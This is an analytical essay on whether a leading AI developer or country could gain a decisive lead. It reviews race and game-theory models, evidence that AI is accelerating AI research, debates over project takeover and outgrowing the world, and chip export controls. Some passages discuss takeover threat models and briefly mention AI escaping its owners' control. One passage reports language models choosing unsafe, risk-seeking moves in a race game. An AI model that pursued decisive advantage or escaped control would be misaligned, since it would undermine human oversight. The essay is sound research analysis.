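The top of the range for λT is shakier still. Sytsma took it from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, who considered what happens when AI takes over the work of improving AI software. Software progress has recently been equivalent to doubling compute every six months, or growth of about 1.4 a year in logarithms, and full automation might multiply that pace by three to six. Sytsma used a factor of four, then assumed that half of software progress matters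 for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounded this down to 0.50. Both fractions are guesses, though he cites evidence for the half, and the answer would be zero if copying wiped out all of the extra speed. The units also don't match. The calculation gives the speed at which a gap opens when only one side has automated research, while λT is a speed per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

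Including some of the other factors the model omits would make convergence more likely. Copying may get easier as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that including this effect would make fewer runs diverge and turn limitless gaps into very large but finite ones. If AI could not replace people completely, the feedback from deployment would also be weaker for as long as human work remained important. The model also leaves out alliances, wars, third countries and AI that escapes its owners' control.

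### How far AI already speeds up AI research

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on the loop that λT represents. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of research at Anthropic, which METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon measurements, carried out between August and October. METR looked at internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, which faster growth in training compute did not explain. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

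Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline for "previous pace" and calls the report's findings consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the findings with Anthropic's safety policy, which defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic had said it might reach that threshold imminently, but Cotra thinks it had already done so.

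The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that a doubled pace of progress, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, means that AI alone multiplies progress by about 1.7. They had not expected this so soon. They all now think that AI will probably reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that level, a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Three months earlier, the one who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

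Putting 1.7 in place of four in Sytsma's formula gives:

0.25 × 0.5 × (1.7 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.12

That is positive, though much closer to zero than to his upper limit, and it still depends on his two fractions. It also assumes that only the leader's research has sped up. If OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies are speeding up by similar amounts, the acceleration at Anthropic mostly reflects a trend across the whole field and is little evidence of whether any one developer will get far ahead.

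Progress can be fast now without continuing to accelerate. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's finding is strong evidence for the link from better models to more labour. It is also evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop extra labour from helping at all, since progress had already doubled. But the shortage could start to limit progress later, and some better algorithms may only show up in larger training runs. Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up until it reaches superintelligence, would follow.

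Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one through better software alone, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. If the leader made three years of progress in one, a follower six months behind at the start of the explosion would at first fall a year and a half behind, measured at the earlier pace of progress, unless its own research had also sped up.

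### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

An AI project may gain a decisive lead without an intelligence explosion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that one AI project would be able to take over at 30% or more.

The historical half of his argument is about military power. He claims that in several periods since 1700, the strongest nation could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when ironclad steamships arrived. No country took over the world because none got 30 years ahead. Dividing that 30-year lead by 10 to 100 gives his estimate of 0.3 to 3 years for AI.

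The other half is about how a project could get such a lead when the rest of the world, taken together, innovates faster. If each project can either publish its discoveries or hoard them, everyone can use what is public, and the project in front is the one with the largest private hoard. It therefore only needs to out-invent its nearest rival, not all the others combined. Kokotajlo expected hoards to last, because leaks and spying would not speed up 10 or 100 times along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Companies also would not have to sell their secrets to survive, since DeepMind had lost money for years with its parent company's support.

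He gave the example of a leading company whose one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But his multipliers give 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years his argument requires. By his standard, a six-month lead is decisive only if progress becomes at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument for a different reason, which was that leads measured in months shrink as the whole field speeds up. According to his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, if the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets 90% from public research, keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration is nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant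 research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

This fits well with the RAND model, in which λT rises with the discoveries a developer keeps to itself and falls with those it shares or leaks. Kokotajlo's 30% is a guess at the point where the first effect outweighs the second, and nobody has measured the share for any company in 2026.

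### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought reaches a similar question from economic growth. Today a rich country and a poor one can grow at the same percentage rate, and their relative sizes stay the same. With AI and robots able to do all work, output could buy more labour, which would produce more output, and growth itself could speed up. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to have a large effect of this kind. He illustrates it with the equation:

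Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation, a larger economy grows faster. If one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, the smaller has reached only 1.67 by the time the larger reaches 10, so a two-fold lead has become six-fold. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe growth only over a limited period.

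If everyone else trades freely, however, the leader competes with their combined economy, and in this model it outgrows them only if it starts with more than half of world output. America produces about a quarter, though America and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eight-fold during the Industrial Revolution and says a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (Since an eight-fold rise from a quarter would exceed 100%, I apply it to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from one third to eight thirds and bring America's share to 73%.)

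No country makes everything it needs. America would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce advanced chips alone. Forethought considers this a setback that a determined country could withstand. If cutting off trade reduced everybody's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of the total, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

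Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that the technology will spread to other countries. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside any one country. An American company would earn most by having its AI direct German workers in German factories, and the robots built there could then build the next generation in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales on a huge scale. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that a bloc of America and its allies would extend existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in its own country might also try to keep the technology from spreading.

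A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay thinks this overrates diffusion. Once AI does all the research, no human engineers know the secrets, so rivals have nobody to recruit as a spy, and their weaker AI will make it harder for them to hack the leader. On that view, even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it entered the intelligence explosion years ahead, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. But if the world still has years of factory building ahead when software progress slows, followers could obtain equally good AI in time to compete.

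### The case that leads erode

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For instance, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, places AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

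Their view has consequences for leads between countries, which they do not discuss. If capable models stay widely available, λT is negative. If hospitals, courts and factories change slowly, β is probably small, and ρ is small because a better model does not quickly lead to wider use. With values like these, the RAND model moves towards the scaling wall, and gaps close.

Kapoor and colleagues also question the evidence for self-reinforcing research. Most tests of it use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The same objection applies to METR's study, since much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR was measuring how fast a company improves its models when people and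 AI work together, and AI can speed that up considerably even if it can't write a good paper alone.

Slow institutions slow both the leader and the follower, so they do not always favour the follower. In Sytsma's simulations, slow investment delayed large gaps far more often than it prevented them. A country that reorganised its industry around AI early might also hold that advantage longer than one based on a better model, since factories, power stations and trained managers are harder to copy. Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that appeared to match American ones in January 2025. Its success narrowed the gap in capabilities but not the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. He adds that China's record of building and deploying at scale could help it gain an advantage without having the best models.

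## How rules change the incentive to race

Sytsma's simulations use fixed rates of progress, but real developers choose how fast to go, and the best speed for each depends on what its rivals do. In most game-theoretic models of this choice, each player picks a mix of speed and safety, the first to arrive wins a prize, and speed adds to the risk of a catastrophe that hurts everyone. Papers on these models usually report a level of risk or an arrival date, not the size of the winner's lead, but the equations often contain enough information to work out who wins and by how much.

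### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and m. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest-scoring team builds the first AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

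A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. With m = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
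|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them generally raise the risk. But extra teams can lower it when capability matters much more than risk-taking (a large m) and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. They then choose precautions suited to an average race, whereas a team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

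The most capable team wins in all three cases, but the race affects how carefully it builds its AI. When every team has full information and enmity is 1, the winner's safety level equals its capability lead over the second team. It uses its whole lead for precautions and finishes level with the second team, which takes none.

The average gap between the best two teams is m/(n + 1), or 0.17 with five teams and 0.33 with two. If mergers reduced five teams to two, disasters would become less likely, but the leader's average advantage would double. Anything that shrinks the lead, such as faster copying, reduces the precautions the leader can take without falling behind.

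### Three companies and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts months on the race. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If a company gives capability research a share x of its compute, it finishes after T months, where:

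2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

At a share of 50%, T is 18 months. Halving the share to 25% adds only four months, because compute keeps growing and a slower company has more of it for the later work.

Slower progress also gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the prospects of all three. If they avoid one, each company has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. Company i's chance of the prize is:

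e^(−0.075 × Tᵢ) / (the sum of the same term for all three companies)

A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time.

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total danger before a company will accept it. If the three companies decided together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard would be enough, which just covers the cost of waiting. A company that is racing demands:

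N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the 0.075 in the prize formula and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each of the three companies considers only its own third of the shared danger. The rest of the sum is the value of getting ahead.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
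|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In every row the companies finish together and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so the common rule greatly reduces the danger without changing any company's chance of winning.

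That result depends on an equal start. Suppose one company begins with enough of an advantage to finish three months ahead at full speed. By Gan's equations, the common rule, which limits research equally, would lengthen that lead to almost five months. The rule would also give followers about four more years to copy the leader, but the model doesn't include copying.

### One company's restraint, publication and audits

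If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down a little too but still leave it far behind. The last two columns below follow from Gan's formulas for arrival dates and the prize.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one company restrained | Catastrophe, same rule for all | Months behind rivals | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 10 | 19% |
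| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14 | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 49 | 1.3% |

When only one company follows the rule, risk falls by less than a third as much as it would if every company followed it, and that company falls behind. In the 10% case, it has covered less than a quarter of the capability scale when its rivals reach the end. But those two rivals finish level, so a rule on one company doesn't give either of them a lead over the other.

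If all three companies published their capability findings immediately, they would work from the same frontier, and extra research could not put any of them ahead. Each company's research would also make that shared frontier more dangerous, so each company would weigh the full danger against its own benefit from arriving sooner. Gan finds that the companies would then choose to slow to the pace of the common rule. Secret research or delayed publication would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals could read the findings too, so publication might also reduce the country's lead over them.

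Safety audits alone do not slow the race in this model. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limits on speed. If audits raised the share of compute that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. The accord would not change the relative positions of the model's three companies, because they would all speed up equally.

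### What Gan assumes

The 18 months is an assumption, while the 69 months is a result. Gan takes the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That example also gives a 40% probability of catastrophe under strict safety regulation, which Gan uses to estimate how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan also assumes that:

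- compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research;
- research becomes ten times as productive during the takeoff period;
- the prize is half the industry's value, and the discount rate is 3% a year;
- half the danger at full speed comes from having capable models and half from advancing them, and three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability scale.

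Gan assumes that racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research and sets κ so that this split is their best choice. The claim that a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5 is not based on market data.

The assumed risk of catastrophe affects how much a lead appears to be worth. In the model, companies would race hard despite a 75% chance of catastrophe only if being first were very valuable. When Gan lowers that chance to 25% and fits the model again, the racing company's threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. That implies a κ of about 0.01, so a year's head start multiplies the odds of winning by only 1.1. The same behaviour could therefore mean that a head start helps considerably or hardly at all, depending on how dangerous the companies think the race is. Neither estimate makes a year's lead close to decisive, since even with the higher κ, a company a year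 ahead of two evenly matched rivals loses the prize 45% of the time.

The common rule still slows development considerably in the milder case, with a research share of 0.72% and a takeoff period of about 48 months. But if full-speed development carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, companies would not choose the assumed 50% at any value of κ.

### When there are more competitors

Gan finds that two companies would race less hard than three, taking 28 months to finish with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put all available compute into capability research and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. Each company brings its own compute, so adding one does not reduce what the others have.

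*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a fixed pool of resources divided among the firms. Splitting the pool among more firms still increases speed and danger, because the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects to be worse off by reaching AGI. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

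The assumption about resources matters when governments consider a merger. A merged company that keeps both partners' compute may gain a large lead over everyone else. Gan's two-company case doesn't include that effect, because in it removing a competitor also removes its compute. So a lower risk of catastrophe in these models isn't evidence that a merger makes a decisive lead less likely.

### Pausing alone or together

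Countries in the real race do not start level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a leader and a follower that each choose to race or pause in developing superintelligence. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/u))

Here d is the leader's advantage in capability and u is the uncertainty about the technology. When d = u, the leader wins 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 73% of the time. (u is not a standard deviation, which for this curve would be about 1.8u.)

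If a racer wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing also gives an advantage of 0.15 over a rival that pauses, which equals 1.5 units of uncertainty when u = 0.1. If the leader pauses alone, d/u falls from 1 to −0.5 and its chance of winning falls to 38%. If the follower pauses alone, d/u rises to 2.5 and the leader's chance rises to 92%. Only a leader more than 0.15 ahead can pause alone and remain the favourite.

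Winning narrowly is not the same as gaining a decisive lead. To see the difference, suppose that the final lead varies around these expected values along the same S-shaped curve, and that a lead of 2u is decisive for either country:

| Who pauses | Leader wins | Leader gets a decisive lead | Follower gets a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Leader only | 38% | 8% | 18% |
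| Follower only | 92% | 62% | 1% |

The threshold of 2u is only an illustration. If the leader pauses alone, the total chance of a decisive lead falls slightly, from 32% to 26%, but the follower's chance of gaining one more than triples. If both pause, none of the odds change.

Whether the countries would agree to pause depends on C, the cost of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. In the same example, if winning is worth everything and losing nothing, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these minimum values of C at which each country prefers to pause:

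| Country | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Follower | 2.8 | 13.4 |

The follower is harder to persuade to pause because a race gives it a chance to overtake. Below 2.8, both countries race. Between 2.8 and 4.3, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. Above 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response is to pause too. If the loser still received 30% of the benefits, the follower would join a pause at 1.7 instead of 2.8, so a credible promise to share the gains can partly substitute for a rule.

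With a longer lead (d = 2u), the leader pauses and the follower races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but the leader accepts this because racing as well would be too dangerous.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, get a different answer about restraint by one side. In their RAND model, two evenly matched countries can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to arrive gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from one half to x. Both pay a cost c if either accelerates. Each prefers to accelerate even when its rival does not if:

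(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For instance, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, the left side is 1.8. If c is 1, a race is the only stable outcome, although both countries would prefer mutual restraint. If c is 3, mutual restraint is also stable. Under a joint rule, each country again has a 50% chance of being first, while a country that keeps to the rule alone has only a 20% chance.

No country in this model ever restrains itself while the other accelerates, because it would suffer the full harm c anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a leader that pauses and still wins prevents the catastrophe. Gan's model falls between these two, since each company adds a third of the danger. Much of the disagreement about whether a leader should slow down alone comes from different assumptions about whose development causes the harm.

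RAND's repeated version adds the income countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely in any one round and cautious development pays better in the meantime, the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries cautious. The threat is less likely to work as AGI gets close.

### Waiting for the follower

In the models so far, firms choose their strategy or speed only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms vary their speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at any time. A safety threshold, representing safety research and institutions' readiness, rises at a constant speed g, and disaster becomes possible when the leader's capability exceeds it. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

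The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how much danger a race from the safety threshold would create:

- below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not;
- between that value and (1 − g) × α, both racing and pacing are equilibria;
- above (1 − g) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms at all times is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. These conditions apply to firms that base their decisions only on the current state of the race.

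Under racing, both firms go at full speed and the gap between them never changes. Under pacing, a leader that is not too far above the safety threshold slows or stops, the follower catches up, and the two then advance together. So in this model a successful agreement removes the lead, though a different rule that slows the frontier equally can preserve it. The lead survived under Gan's common rule because that rule limits everyone's research effort, while pacing limits how far the frontier may go and leaves the follower free to reach it.

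Secrecy can let a firm break out of this arrangement. Suppose a rival can see a firm's capability only after a lag of L months. A firm that secretly goes to full speed while its rival keeps to speed g will be ahead by:

(1 − g) × L

With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, its lead equals three months of full-speed progress when the rival finds out. If both then race, the lead stays that size. For intermediate levels of danger, Fudenberg and Koh find a maximum lag beyond which restraint breaks down. When danger is high enough, restraint can last however long the lag is, because getting ahead is not worth the risk.

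This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to choose a lower one. When firms can respond over time, each can slow down because it expects the other to notice and do the same.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a related paper by the same economists, supports that explanation with a model in which stopping is irreversible. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both know they are rational, and the danger eventually outweighs the gains from getting ahead, the race ends by a definite point. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster. But better detection can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first, so more transparency does not always help.

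### People and language models in a race game

These models assume that players calculate their best choices, and experiments have begun to test whether they do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play in pairs. In each round, a Safe move took a player one step forward, while an Unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, which the two split if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

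The researchers had planned to test whether people played more safely at 90% than at 60%, and found no difference. People's general taste for risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was an Unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round, after which the odds were about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model. People also tended to play Unsafe more when they were behind and less when they were ahead, but this finding is weaker because its statistical significance depended on which variables the researchers included. Both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned.

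If people behave this way, the follower speeds up and the leader relaxes, which makes leads smaller. But in the game, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player's expected payoff is about 99, even after allowing for a 10% chance of losing everything. A half-step lead may be worth less in real AI markets. The game also puts only the winner at risk, whereas in Gan's model the danger falls on everyone.

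In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People's strategies varied widely, while most models each used a narrow range.

A model can make a legal move without keeping track of the state of the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. When they gave it the arithmetic for each choice, its Unsafe rate rose from 52% to 61%, although the game was unchanged.

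The study also included races with three to five players and found no consistent effect from adding competitors. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20% of its moves when it was in front and 33% when it was last, much as people take more risks when they fall behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the model played Unsafe more often in front (63%) than in last place (50%).

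## Restricting access to chips

The race models usually start competitors with equal resources, whereas governments use export controls on chips to preserve a gap in resources. The United States restricts chip sales to China so that Chinese developers have less compute, run fewer experiments, train smaller models and fall further behind.

Chip restrictions can lose their effect at every step. Chinese companies can smuggle the chips they can't buy legally, rent them abroad or buy from Chinese manufacturers. Beijing can concentrate a small national supply in one large project. A developer that is short of compute can still keep up by copying others' work, so even a large compute ratio (the leader's available compute divided by the follower's) may produce only a modest lead.

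### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. In January 2025 the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the licensing requirements to most of the world and to the weights of some closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce this rule.

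In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China. The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American users receive, so the allowance stops growing once American buyers move to newer chips. Chinese buyers must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

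US approval of chip exports to China doesn't guarantee sales, because the Chinese government discourages its companies from relying on American chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects it to keep doing so through procurement mandates and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, whatever chips the United States allows China to buy.

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. BIS sought to prevent this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that it filed on 16 November and that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

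The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted across all data centres that work as a linked whole. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

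The rule still allows some remote access. BIS will judge applications case by case, and the recommendation systems of shops and social networks are exempt. A Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training a large model but adequate for running smaller ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can also build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

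### Smuggling and rental

Most estimates of China's compute are in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting already document close to the lower end, so the uncertainty is mainly about how much smuggling went undetected.

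Trade records give independent evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues find that China also reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its first destination, so the difference shows servers passing through third countries. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 suggest AI hardware. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other chips through purchases by Chinese universities and through a $4.6 billion importer with a complicated ownership structure.

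Renting compute abroad has become at least as important to Chinese AI companies as smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that these companies rented 24% of their compute abroad and got 22% from smuggled chips, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*. The institute also projected that if the trend before the November rule continued, China's compute would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million, as the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

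If the new rule removed all of that rental and nothing replaced it, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, 32% less than it otherwise would, and the compute ratio would rise by 47%. The real effect will probably be smaller, because some data centres will get licences and some customers will turn to smugglers. On the other hand, the owners of the chips that Chinese companies stop renting can rent them to American developers instead.

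Early signs suggest that compute has become scarcer. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that even before the rule, Nvidia had begun requiring its overseas cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese use, and the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. After the rule, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, and a developer from the United Arab Emirates cancelled a land purchase in Malaysia. High prices are evidence that controls are restricting supply, but they also make smuggling more profitable.

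Enforcement is still understaffed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had eight export control officers overseas in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 by the end of 2027, if Congress funds them. Political pressure can also slow enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies only in late November, after the reports came out.

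### What China makes itself

Chinese factories could make this enforcement less important, but in 2026 they are far from doing so. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The estimate for the United States is 6.89 million, or 43 to 111 times as many. Epoch AI estimates a smaller gap and expects Huawei's chips to supply just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's global shipments.

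The shortfall is in both the power and the number of chips. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and says the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI sees a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, as the main obstacle to producing more chips. Huawei has nonetheless moved up the release of a new training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

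China appears to have enough data-centre capacity to use many more chips than it has. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and 56 in the United States. The United States therefore has about 2.3 times as much, a much smaller lead than any estimate of its lead in compute. These figures include ordinary data centres as well as those built for AI.

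### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group estimates how two American policies would change the ratio between all the AI compute installed in the United States and all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the government enforces its controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

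| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 (the peak) | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

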